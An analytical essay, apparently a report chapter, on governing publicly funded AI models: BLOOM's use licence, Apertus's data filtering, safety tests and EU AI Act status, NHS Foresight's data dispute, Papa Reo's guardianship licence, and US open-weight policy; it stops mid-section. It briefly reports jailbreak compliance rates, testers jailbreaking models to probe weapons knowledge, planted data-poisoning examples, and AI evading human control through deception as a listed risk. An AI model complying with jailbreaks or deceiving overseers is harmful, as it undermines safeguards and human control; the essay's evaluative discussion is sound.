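Developers usually drop the licence terms when they build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the developer had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the application kept that kind of licence in only 0.4% of links.

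*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a different sample, put the figure at 4.2%. For StarCoder, a code-writing model from a successor project to BigScience, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the model's terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift towards permissive licences when developers on Hugging Face made new models from existing ones.

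These studies measured licence labels, not what people did with the models, so they don't show which applications broke the rules. But the next user usually learns about the restrictions from the label, so it would be quite ordinary for the asylum contractor not to know about them.

There is even less evidence of enforcement. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no court had tested the clauses and that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". They support these licences and created a tool for writing them, so they had no reason to exaggerate the problem. They also noted that academics and small organisations may struggle to find out how others use their models.

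### The open-source objection and the reply

Open-source supporters object to BLOOM's list of forbidden uses because free software must allow people to run it for any purpose. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundary between open-source and open-weight AI as unsettled, but BLOOM's restrictions put it outside the traditional definition of open source. The restrictions may also prevent developers from combining BLOOM with material under some open-source licences, such as the GPL, which do not let anyone add restrictions to derived works.

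The clauses can also deter people with legitimate aims. On the project's feedback page, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, complained that the labelling rule affected the entire field. Read literally, the asylum clause would stop a charity from using BLOOM to translate an applicant's statement for her lawyer. The ban on breaking any applicable law could cover a journalist in a country where criticising the government is a crime. A fraudster will ignore the licence, but a university's lawyers may advise against using the model for such reasons.

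Defenders reply that a licence states what a community considers unacceptable and gives it grounds to act. Jernite and colleagues call their licence a legal tool "to assert community control over potential model misuses". This argument is persuasive when the users are companies or public bodies, which have reputations to protect and lawyers who read contracts, but much less so when they are anonymous. Nor does a licence justify publishing a model if a single misuse could be catastrophic. BLOOM was not that dangerous, so the licence was a reasonable addition to an open release, but it could not replace tests of the finished model.

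A public institution could make such a licence more useful by naming an organisation with the money and legal standing to enforce it. Community-held licences, which a later section covers, have an obvious candidate for that role. The institution should also publish an address for complaints and write exceptions for research and for work that helps the people a clause is meant to protect. In BLOOM's case, GENCI could have asked for all this before it granted the computing time, when BigScience still needed its approval.

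## Apertus: a fully open model from Swiss public institutions

The Swiss team that released Apertus in September 2025 put most of its effort into the training data, whereas BigScience had relied on a licence to discourage misuse of BLOOM. The team came mainly from ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS gave over 10 million processor hours to this and related models. The board that oversees the federal institutes provided further funding, and the telecommunications company Swisscom also contributed.

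Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the team released the weights, the code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and the scripts for rebuilding the training data from public datasets.

### Opt-outs and personal data

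Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay out. Many owners blocked AI companies' crawlers only after years of copying, and developers who respect these files usually apply the rules that were in force when a page was copied. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took a stricter approach with Apertus. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text.

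The method counts the lack of an objection as consent, since sites without a robots.txt file stayed in the data. It also leaves the choice to the site's owner, so a woman who described her illness on a forum depends on the forum's owner to block crawlers.

To remove personal data, the team's software replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet) with placeholders. It did not search for names, home addresses or phone numbers, and it skipped the code and mathematics data because of false alarms. EPFL's announcement that the team filtered the data "to remove personal data" therefore overstates what the software did. Another filter removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages.

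### Training that discourages recitation

The team also changed the training method to reduce memorisation, using Goldfish loss. Normally a model learns from its error on every token it predicts. Goldfish loss ignores the error on about one token in 50. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so the same ones are skipped whenever an identical passage appears. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. A 500-token passage contains about ten skipped tokens. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

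Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by adding passages from out-of-copyright books to the training data, some of them 128 times. Given the beginning of each passage, the models generally reproduced the rest no more closely than they did for books they had never seen. Of 10,672 passages, the models largely reproduced 22, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These works appear on the web in many slightly different layouts. An extra line break changes which tokens the algorithm skips, so the model can learn a token skipped in one copy from another.

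This is good evidence that Apertus will rarely reproduce long copyrighted texts. It is weaker evidence about personal details, which are usually short. A name and street address might take ten tokens, and the algorithm has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of skipping none of them.

### Registration and a filter that never came

To download the first version of Apertus, people had to give their name, country and affiliation and accept the terms of use, according to a copy of the model card, *Apertus*, from the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), which the two universities run. The form did not ask how they planned to use the model. It gave the developers a record of who had downloaded Apertus, but this was not managed access.

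The terms may not reach everyone who uses the model. A contributor to *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that anyone may pass on a copy under the Apache licence alone, so the recipient never has to accept the use policy. BLOOM's licence, by contrast, required people to pass on its restrictions. Under the Apertus policy, users are also responsible for any personal data the model produces and are asked to protect the two universities against legal claims arising from their use.

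The same policy promised a filter for personal data. People could ask the institute to delete their details, and the institute would publish a file of hashes, digital fingerprints of those details. A user's software could then block any output that matched a fingerprint. *Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI's model card for the first version, "strongly" advises users to download the filter every six months but also states that no filter is available.

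The developers changed the plan for Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, there is still no output filter, but the developers will update their data filters after deletion requests and publish new weights at least twice a year. These updates may not achieve much, because the developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1, and removing someone's details from the new data does not remove what the model learned from them earlier.

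### What the team tested before release

The technical report includes several standard safety tests. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with requests for help with things such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. The requests include both plain ones and jailbreaks, which use tricks to get round a model's training to refuse. BBQ measures social bias, and ToxiGen measures whether a model recognises subtly hateful text. The table compares the larger Apertus with two other fully open models, EuroLLM and OLMo 2, and two open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

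| Model | Complied with plain harmful requests (lower is better) | Complied with jailbreaks (lower is better) | BBQ score (higher is better) | ToxiGen score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3% | 36.2% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3% | 8.5% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7% | 25.1% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 24.7% | 41.6% | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.1% | 10.1% | 70.8% | 86.2% |

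Apertus refused most plain requests but complied with more than a third of the jailbreaks. Another test gave similar results in each of 12 languages, but the training data covers 1,811, and the team acknowledges that it could not test them all.

HarmBench mostly measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not how useful its answers are. Ability matters more for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recognised this and tested some dangerous abilities by hand, after jailbreaking the models so that refusals would not mask those abilities.

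The testers asked for ways to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons from household materials. Some answers contained fragments that a layperson might find convincing, but none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than sources that can be found quickly. The testers also described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. The models gave general safety warnings and never recognised a possible weapon. Their answers about military tactics were not detailed enough to use in combat.

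The team also tried to produce disinformation in less common languages. Detection software consistently identified the text as machine-written, and in the smallest languages the mistakes were obvious to human readers. Apertus usually refused to confirm false medical beliefs, such as the idea that bleach cures a virus, but it did worse in smaller languages. The team accepted this weakness partly because other open models were worse.

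It concluded that its findings did not justify delaying the release. The weapons tests were sensible, especially the decision to jailbreak the models first, but an outsider cannot judge how thorough they were because the report does not give the number of questions, the languages used or a pass mark. The team was also assessing its own model.

The team ruled resistance to jailbreaks out of scope because it expects whoever deploys Apertus to add protective software. This expectation is reasonable for a company running a chatbot, but it does not address a malicious user with a private copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report trying to fine-tune the model on hazardous material, testing whether it could break into computer systems, or measuring whether it helps a novice more than a search engine does.

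### A charter for the model's answers

The team also tried to give Apertus values that Swiss people would accept. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm, neutrality in public debate and keeping humans in control. It then used Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, to rate answers to controversial questions on a scale of 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. The team trained Apertus to favour the higher-rated answers.

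The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents to find out whether the public agreed with the charter, and used the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. For the average article, 72% thought chatbots should always follow it and another 19% thought they usually should. The team reports 97% agreement, but this figure excludes people who were neutral or unsure.

It is unsurprising that few people disagreed with the articles, which are meant to make chatbots accurate, polite and safe. Respondents saw them only after the team had written them. A separate ranking was more informative because respondents had to choose between priorities. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and support for collective decision-making fairly low. The survey had no questions about whether the team should publish the weights or which risks would be unacceptable. The developers plan to open the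 charter to wider participation, which would bring it closer to co-design.

### What the EU AI Act asks of Apertus

Switzerland is not in the EU, but the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A separate exemption covers research before a model reaches the market. This let the team train Apertus without a provider's duties, but the exemption ended when the team offered the model to the public, including companies. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the date the institute placed version 1.5 on the EU market.

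A provider of a general-purpose model normally has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- to give information to companies that build on the model;
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training data.

Free and open-source models are exempt from only the first two obligations, and they lose that exemption if they pose systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* confirms that all providers must use the official template for the summary. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply. The Swiss institute has not signed it but publishes documentation for it.

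The exemption applies only if the licence is open. One contributor to the forum thread suspects that the clause protecting the universities from claims imposes a restriction that the Apache licence does not. If regulators agreed, Apertus might lose the exemption, but this would change little in practice because the team already publishes so much.

Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI would apply from 2 August 2025. The first version of Apertus came out a month later, so the rules applied to it from its release, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches for most of its first year.

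Above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes systemic risk, a provider must not only evaluate the model and reduce the risk but also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open licence gives no exemption from these duties. The usual formula puts the larger Apertus below the threshold:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed count that included operations the formula ignores, and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. By either count, Apertus used about two-thirds of the compute that would have triggered the presumption.

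### Legal compliance and misuse

A model can meet all of these requirements without anyone checking whether it could help someone make a weapon. For example, a chemist's paper on a toxic compound would pass every Apertus filter if it had a permissive licence, contained no email addresses or insults, and appeared on a website that allows crawlers. The team could lawfully train on it, although a misuse reviewer might want to leave it out. But the team had to remove harmless text, such as a newspaper's recipe column, if the newspaper blocked AI crawlers.

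The Apertus team put much more work into compliance than into reviewing misuse. Its named advisers included two lawyers from the firm Vischer, who wrote a separate assessment of how Swiss law applies to training data. The team also accepted a considerable loss of performance to comply with licences. In an experiment with the smaller model, removing fine-tuning data with unsuitable licences lowered the average score on 13 tests by almost 6% and roughly halved the score on one version of a general-knowledge test. The team's advisers also included computer-security researchers, but the misuse review in the report consists of the standard tests and manual checks.

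Even the compliance work was incomplete. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by an Irish research group, gave the newer model's training-data summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The developers said they used crawlers but left out the details. According to the summary, they also reused their January 2025 list of opt-outs, although the new training data runs to April 2026. If a website began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2025, older copies of it could therefore still be in the data.

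### Whether the review changed with Apertus 1.5

The newer version also accepts images and audio, uses software tools better, and has an optional mode in which it reasons through a problem before answering. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, which raises its estimated training compute to 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the threshold.

The developers also expanded the safety tests. The model card now lists WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It also lists MultiJail, which tests harmful requests in several languages, so jailbreaks are no longer entirely out of scope. The card does not list HarmBench, so the two versions will be harder to compare.

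However, the card gives no scores. When the developers published the weights, they promised the results in a technical report "in the coming weeks". EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes the new abilities but does not mention safety tests. The team may well have seen good results before publishing, but nobody outside the team could check them while there was still time to delay the release.

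### How much testing a weaker model needs

There is a good case for testing a model like Apertus only lightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, the first 70-billion-parameter version scored 30.6%, not much better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone could already download, scored 59.6%. A person who wanted help with a chemical weapon would have had little reason to choose Apertus, so its marginal risk in that area was probably very small. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project, says in the 2026 announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Testing also takes staff away from other work, and a long delay would have held up useful applications. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

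In the team's own tests, however, Apertus translated between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama 3.3 70B. A propagandist or fraudster targeting Romansh speakers might therefore prefer it. The team deserves credit for testing disinformation in small languages, but a few manual checks were not enough for the area where the model was most likely to add risk.

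Comparison with the frontier also becomes a poor guide to risk over time, because a university model can stay well behind the best models as they improve and still become capable enough to be dangerous. Users can also add abilities, for example by fine-tuning the model on specialist data or connecting it to tools. As with GPT-SW3, the existence of better models does not stop a weaker one from causing unintended harm.

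A proportionate review would not have to be expensive. The team could run a test such as WMDP on Apertus and on the best models already available for download. If Apertus scored clearly lower, the team could fine-tune a copy on hazardous material in a secure setting and end the hazard testing if the gap remained. It could use the time saved to test the model in small languages, with paid testers who speak them. An outside reviewer should see the results before release. The reviewer could also check the artificial examples that the team planted in the training data to study data poisoning, in which an attacker uses such material to change a model's behaviour. These examples are probably harmless, but a canton that relies on the model should not have to depend on the developers' assurance.

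If each update adds another 2 trillion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model will pass 10²⁵ training operations after three or four more updates. The law would then ordinarily require the team to run a full evaluation, even if Apertus were still far behind the best models.

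## People whose data train the model: NHS Foresight and Papa Reo

The Apertus team surveyed Swiss residents about how its chatbot should behave, but not about the training data. Two other publicly funded projects used data from people who had a strong claim to be consulted. Foresight was trained on the de-identified medical records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations objected. In New Zealand, the Papa Reo project builds speech technology for te reo Māori, the Māori language, using recordings that a community broadcaster gathered and still controls.

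### A model that continues medical histories

Foresight processes a patient's record much as a language model processes a sentence. Doctors and hospitals record each diagnosis or operation as a standard code, and the model learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones. To estimate a woman's risk of a heart attack within a year, a researcher can have the model continue her record 100 times. If 12 of the continuations include a heart attack in that year, the estimated risk is 12%.

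The first version of Foresight, described in *Foresight* (2022), used records from individual hospitals, and five clinicians tested its forecasts. Its funders included the NHS AI Lab and the National Institute for Health Research. Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained a national version from scratch. Ellershaw, one of the developers, reports in the slides *Foresight* (2025) that this version has 243 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion medical events from eight datasets. Training took four days on eight processors. Ellershaw calls it a foundation model, which is fair because it can forecast any event in its vocabulary.

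It is a very small one. If each event counts as one token and the model saw each event once, the usual formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (243 × 10⁶) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is less than 1/8,000 of the 10²³ floating-point operations at which the European Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. None of the compute thresholds described earlier would have brought Foresight to a regulator's attention.

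The researchers wanted the whole population because smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. One of them told pharmaphorum (*AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*) that a model can benefit patients with every condition only if its training data include those conditions. This is a good scientific reason to use everyone's records, but it also means the project could not work by recruiting volunteers.

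### What approvals the project had

NHS England keeps linked medical records in its Secure Data Environment, a trusted research environment. The Foresight team worked there under a data sharing agreement for a larger programme, COVID-IMPACT-UK. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the programme and approved its individual projects. One of the datasets held coded records from general practitioners (GPs), which the NHS had collected since 2020 for Covid purposes only.

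Much of what is known about the approvals comes from medConfidential, a campaign group for medical privacy that is openly hostile to the project. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Centre's own rules. Researchers sent each proposal to an Approvals and Oversight Board, which could accept it, attach conditions or turn it down. Members of the public took part, and the launch publicity quoted one who had been "involved in reviewing and approving this project". The complaint does not show how many took part or whether anyone explained to them how a generative model differs from an ordinary statistical study.

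NHS England's own Advisory Group for Data comments on requests to use NHS records, and a professional advisory group with members from the two main doctors' organisations is supposed to look at any request involving GP data. According to medConfidential, the professional group discussed the wider Covid programme in June 2020 and July 2021, but neither group's minutes record a review of Foresight before its launch.

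NHS England's own records fit this account. Minutes from 15 May 2025 show that the Advisory Group for Data received a basic explanation of the model about a week after the newspapers did (NHS England, 2025). Officials told the group that this kind of data use was "novel" and that NHS England was now examining the governance of similar projects. The need for a basic explanation suggests that the group had not already reviewed Foresight.

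The project therefore had a valid umbrella agreement, an internal approval and some public involvement. But apparently no one outside the programme had advised it on whether an agreement from the first years of the pandemic covered training a generative model.

### What the doctors said patients had permitted

On 29 May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, asking it to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that GPs had not known anyone was using data "collected for Covid-19 research" to train an AI model. He said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, but did not say it had broken the law. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne,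 said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

The doctors had legal standing as well as influence. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that under UK law each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records. Its partners therefore decide how to share the data and are responsible for mistakes. A GP who shares records for one purpose has good reason to object if someone uses them for another.

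NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that strict controls kept the data secure. It nevertheless agreed to a pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

The researchers held that Foresight was Covid research. Ellershaw's slides state repeatedly that the data were available only for that purpose, and describe tests of how well the model predicted about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid infection and during 2023. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) mentioned the Covid limit on 8 May, three weeks before the doctors complained. The campaigners' suggestion that the limit was mentioned only after the outcry is therefore too strong.

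However, only one of the three aims listed in the slides concerns Covid. The others were to show that the NHS could train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use those data. A cancer found late because clinics had closed is a reasonable subject for Covid research, but almost any illness since 2020 could count as an indirect effect of the pandemic. If the permission covers all of them, it hardly restricts anything. The doctors' doubt was reasonable, and NHS England should have raised it with its advisers before training began.

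### Why the secure system did not settle the dispute

The model and its predictions had to stay inside the Secure Data Environment. Companies could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions. These safeguards were stronger than those of any released model in the earlier cases, and they protected well against theft, leaks and misuse by strangers.

The doctors mainly objected to what the patients' data were being used for. If a hospital lets a researcher read patients' files in a locked room to study asthma, and she uses them to study divorce, she has gone beyond what the patients were told, even though nothing has left the room. British data managers often judge research by the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Foresight's defenders mostly pointed to the safe setting, while the objectors questioned whether Foresight was a safe project.

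The two sides also disagreed about how anonymous the data were. NHS England had replaced names and other direct identifiers with a code. Under the ICO's guidance, such data are still personal, because someone with outside knowledge may be able to identify the patients. The launch announcement, UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, however, said that personal information had been "stripped away", and a government minister called the data "anonymised".

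medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children, whose record still contains the dates of her maternity care. A rough calculation supports the point. Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, which allow some 65 billion different sets of three dates. Births are not evenly spread, but England has only a few million mothers of three, so hardly any two would share all three dates. A neighbour who knew the children's birthdays and could search the database would probably find her entire medical history.

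The same group argues that the model may contain patient data too. With 243 million parameters for 57 million people, Foresight has about four parameters per patient, far too few to store everyone's history. Like the genomic models described earlier, it could still have memorised some unusual records. This risk is modest while the model stays in the secure system, but it would become important if NHS England wanted to share the weights with hospitals.

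According to medConfidential, the GP dataset left out patients who had told their GP not to share their records. The broader national opt-out did not apply, because the NHS had a legitimate exception for pandemic work. If Foresight was not Covid research, that exception may not have covered it, and the model may have been trained on the records of people who had opted out. Pausing the project does not remove the effect of those records from the model's weights.

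### What has happened since the pause

By the time of the pause, NHS England had also told the research team to start no new projects under the Covid agreement, according to its minutes of 5 June (NHS England, 2025). A final set of projects was due to go before the Advisory Group for Data a week later. medConfidential reports that the group at first declined to support most of them. This is some evidence that the programme's own board had been more lenient than outside advisers would have been, although the advisers never assessed Foresight itself.

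After that, the review continued largely out of public view. In August, NHS England (2025) updated the group in a confidential session. In September, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). According to a second-hand account in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* (2026), the ICO treated NHS England as the responsible data controller and accepted that the project was Covid research, but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. The investigation report does not seem to be public, so it is difficult to know how serious the ICO considered the breach.

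The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to passages quoted by medConfidential, they had trained several versions of Foresight and measured their performance before losing access, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure system. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the model works. Publicity in May 2025 had described large potential benefits for patients, but nobody outside the project could examine the evidence for them at the time.

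Foresight was still paused more than a year later, according to a copy of NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* saved in July 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has since submitted the project for approval. It also reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allows wider use of the pandemic GP data. The direction may settle whether training later models is a permitted use of the data, but it cannot show that patients had agreed to the training of Foresight. A review by the advisers in 2023 would probably have delayed the project by a few weeks.

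### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the region. Its archive contains decades of interviews with elders who grew up speaking te reo Māori. The staff wanted software to transcribe the interviews, and for that they needed many recordings matched with written text.

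In 2018 Te Hiku Media asked people to read phrases aloud through a website. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, a total of 310 hours. The team trained its first speech recogniser with free software from Mozilla. The New Zealand government then awarded Papa Reo NZ$13 million over seven years. In 2024 NVIDIA, whose tools the team had adopted, reported that the team's transcription was 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes the language with English.

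Contributors to Papa Reo knew who was asking for their recordings and why, and they could decline to take part. Patients whose records trained Foresight had no comparable choice. Consent is less clear for Papa Reo's old radio interviews, because elders who spoke in the 1990s could not have imagined speech recognition, and many have died. Te Hiku Media can ask their families, but NHS England could not realistically do the same for 57 million people.

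### What the guardianship licence allows

Te Hiku Media wrote its own terms for using the data, the Kaitiakitanga Licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, so an organisation looks after the data for the people it came from but does not own it. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask Te Hiku Media, which may agree if the applicant respects Māori values, keeps within what contributors consented to, and passes any benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku Media describes the licence as a work in progress.

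BLOOM's licence lets anyone take the model but forbids certain uses, whereas the Kaitiakitanga Licence gives people no access until the guardian grants it. This makes enforcement much easier, because Te Hiku Media keeps the recordings on its own systems and does not have to pursue people who already have copies. People can also complain to a known organisation, which BLOOM's users and critics lack. However, the terms are vague. Reasonable people could disagree about what "Māori values" means, and a company, or perhaps a court, would find it hard to calculate what share of profits counts as passing the benefit back.

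Most of Papa Reo's models are not foundation models. Its speech recogniser only turns Māori speech into text, and 310 hours of read phrases is a narrow dataset. The team has reused its models and data for related tools, such as one that helps learners with pronunciation, but none of this comes close to a model that others can adapt to many tasks. The project is relevant here because of how it handles data. Developers of large speech models need recordings like these, and a public funder that pays for a national foundation model will eventually ask a community for them.

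### Degrees of participation

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described an eight-rung "ladder" of citizen participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The shorter version below keeps the distinctions that matter for a model.

| Degree | What affected people can do | Foresight | Papa Reo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Find out what the developer has decided | Most patients, if they saw the project's web page or the news | Māori speakers who did not contribute |
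| Consulting | Comment before a decision that others make | Doctors' representatives, on the wider Covid programme in 2020 and 2021 | Applies where Te Hiku Media asks wider Māori opinion |
| Involving | Take part in some of the work or decisions | Public contributors who helped to review the project | People who recorded phrases |
| Shared control | Refuse, so that the developer cannot go ahead alone | Nobody before training | Other Māori organisations, if an agreement gives them a say |
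| Community control | Decide through an organisation of their own | Nobody | The five iwi, through Te Hiku Media |

Foresight reached the middle of the scale for a few people and barely reached the bottom for nearly everyone else. The doctors' organisations stopped the project only by objecting afterwards, and NHS England could have declined their request. In BigScience, fluent speakers shared control over the choice of text for BLOOM but had no comparable power over the model's release. Papa Reo is near the top because the same organisation holds the data, builds the models and decides who gets them.

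More participation is not always better. Giving each of the 57 million patients a veto would have made Foresight impossible, and a panel with real power could represent them better than individual notices that go unread. Shared control might have meant a panel of patients and GPs with the right to refuse the project before training and again before any use outside the secure system. The panel would need independent technical advice, since its members could not otherwise judge a claim that the data were anonymous.

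### Who may speak for a community

Everyone who spoke for patients in the Foresight dispute had a weak mandate. The Data Science Centre worked with its own public contributors. The BMA and the RCGP represent doctors, whose interests sometimes differ from patients', and one reader of Pulse's report accused the objectors of protecting their monopoly. Patients did not elect medConfidential either. Some of the 57 million would surely have been glad to see their records used to predict heart attacks, and only the people running the project spoke for them.

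Te Hiku Media has a better claim because the five iwi own it and its staff live among many of the people they serve. But te reo Māori has several dialects and belongs to all Māori, including those in other regions and in the cities. New Zealand's 2018 census counted about 186,000 people who could hold an everyday conversation in the language. Even if all of that year's contributors were among those speakers, they made up only a little over 1% of them. A southern iwi might want its own speech tools on different terms, and a young Māori programmer might prefer the recordings to be online for anyone to use.

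NIH avoids this problem by relying on each participant's consent, but one person's data can affect people who haven't consented. Her DNA reveals something about her relatives, and her recordings help a machine imitate a dialect that her neighbours also speak. It makes sense to require the individual's permission for her own recording and the community's permission for uses that affect everybody. The funder could ask the guardian organisation to publish its decisions with reasons, let other groups appeal, and have contributors renew its mandate every few years.

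### What researchers lose, and who profits from openness

A linguist without permission cannot test whether Papa Reo's 92% accuracy holds for elderly speakers or for a southern dialect. She also cannot combine the recordings with those of related languages, such as Hawaiian, unless each guardian agrees. These restrictions hinder research considerably because te reo Māori has so little recorded speech compared with English. Te Hiku Media itself benefited from openness when it built its first system with Mozilla's free software.

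Part of the loss is avoidable. The guardian could keep a test set private and score models that outsiders submit, so that outsiders could compare results without hearing the recordings. It could also publish a fast, simple procedure for non-commercial research. In England, the NHS could similarly let independent statisticians into the secure system to check Foresight's predictions. medConfidential suggests a similar arrangement, in which researchers would test the model inside the system and take out only their findings, as in a clinical trial.

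The strongest argument for control is about money. If Te Hiku Media had published its recordings under an ordinary open licence, a large company could have used them in a commercial product and sold it to Māori schools. The volunteers would have done the expensive part of the work unpaid. Māori were punished for a century for speaking their language and then spent decades reviving it, so they have good reason to resent paying for it. But an open release would also have let small Māori businesses build such products, whereas the licence makes them ask first. A rule that charged large companies and let small local ones use the recordings freely would protect the community with less burden on those businesses.

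A data guardian such as Te Hiku Media can protect the recordings it holds, which are cleaner and more useful than scraped ones, but it cannot control what a company collects from the web. OpenAI released its speech model Whisper in 2022, with weights that anyone can download. The Whisper paper lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku Media's volunteers had recorded. Some of this audio may be mislabelled, as OpenAI found with its Welsh data. The Papa Reo team publicly criticised OpenAI for using the language without its speakers' consent.

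### Whether participation changes a model

There is very little measurement of how participation by affected people changes a project. Stanford's reviewers counted how many researchers said that discussing risks had influenced their work, but those discussions were with professors, not affected people. Neither Foresight nor Papa Reo offers a comparison with a similar model built without participation.

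The closest thing to a controlled test of public participation began in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. So participation can change how a model behaves, at least when the developer uses the answers directly in training.

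The participants in that experiment were a sample of the public, not the people whose writing had trained the model, and they had no say over its release. The Foresight pause shows that affected groups can alter what happens to a finished model, but it is a single case and the change came from a complaint. A funder could learn more at modest cost by asking each project to record what its patients' panel or language group requested, which requests the developers accepted, and whether any request changed the data, the tests or the decision to release.

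## The United States and open model weights, 2024 to 2026

A national government can make rules for every developer, rather than for one project at a time as a funder or data guardian does. Since 2023 the United States has considered several times whether to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. It has left publication unrestricted each time, but the surrounding policy has changed. In 2024 officials thought the evidence of danger was too weak to justify restrictions. In 2025 the government wanted American open models to spread around the world. In 2026 it began reviewing the most capable closed models before release and reportedly exempted open ones.

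### The 2023 definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
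- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- evading human control through deception.

A model also met the definition if somebody could easily modify it to do these things, even if its developer had added safeguards. This made sense for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

BLOOM, Apertus and the larger Evo 2 all had enough parameters to meet the order's size condition, but there were other conditions, and nobody has shown that any of the three performs dangerous tasks at a high level. Foresight, with 243 million parameters, was far too small to qualify, regardless of its capabilities. The order set a separate compute threshold for biological models.

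### The advice to monitor

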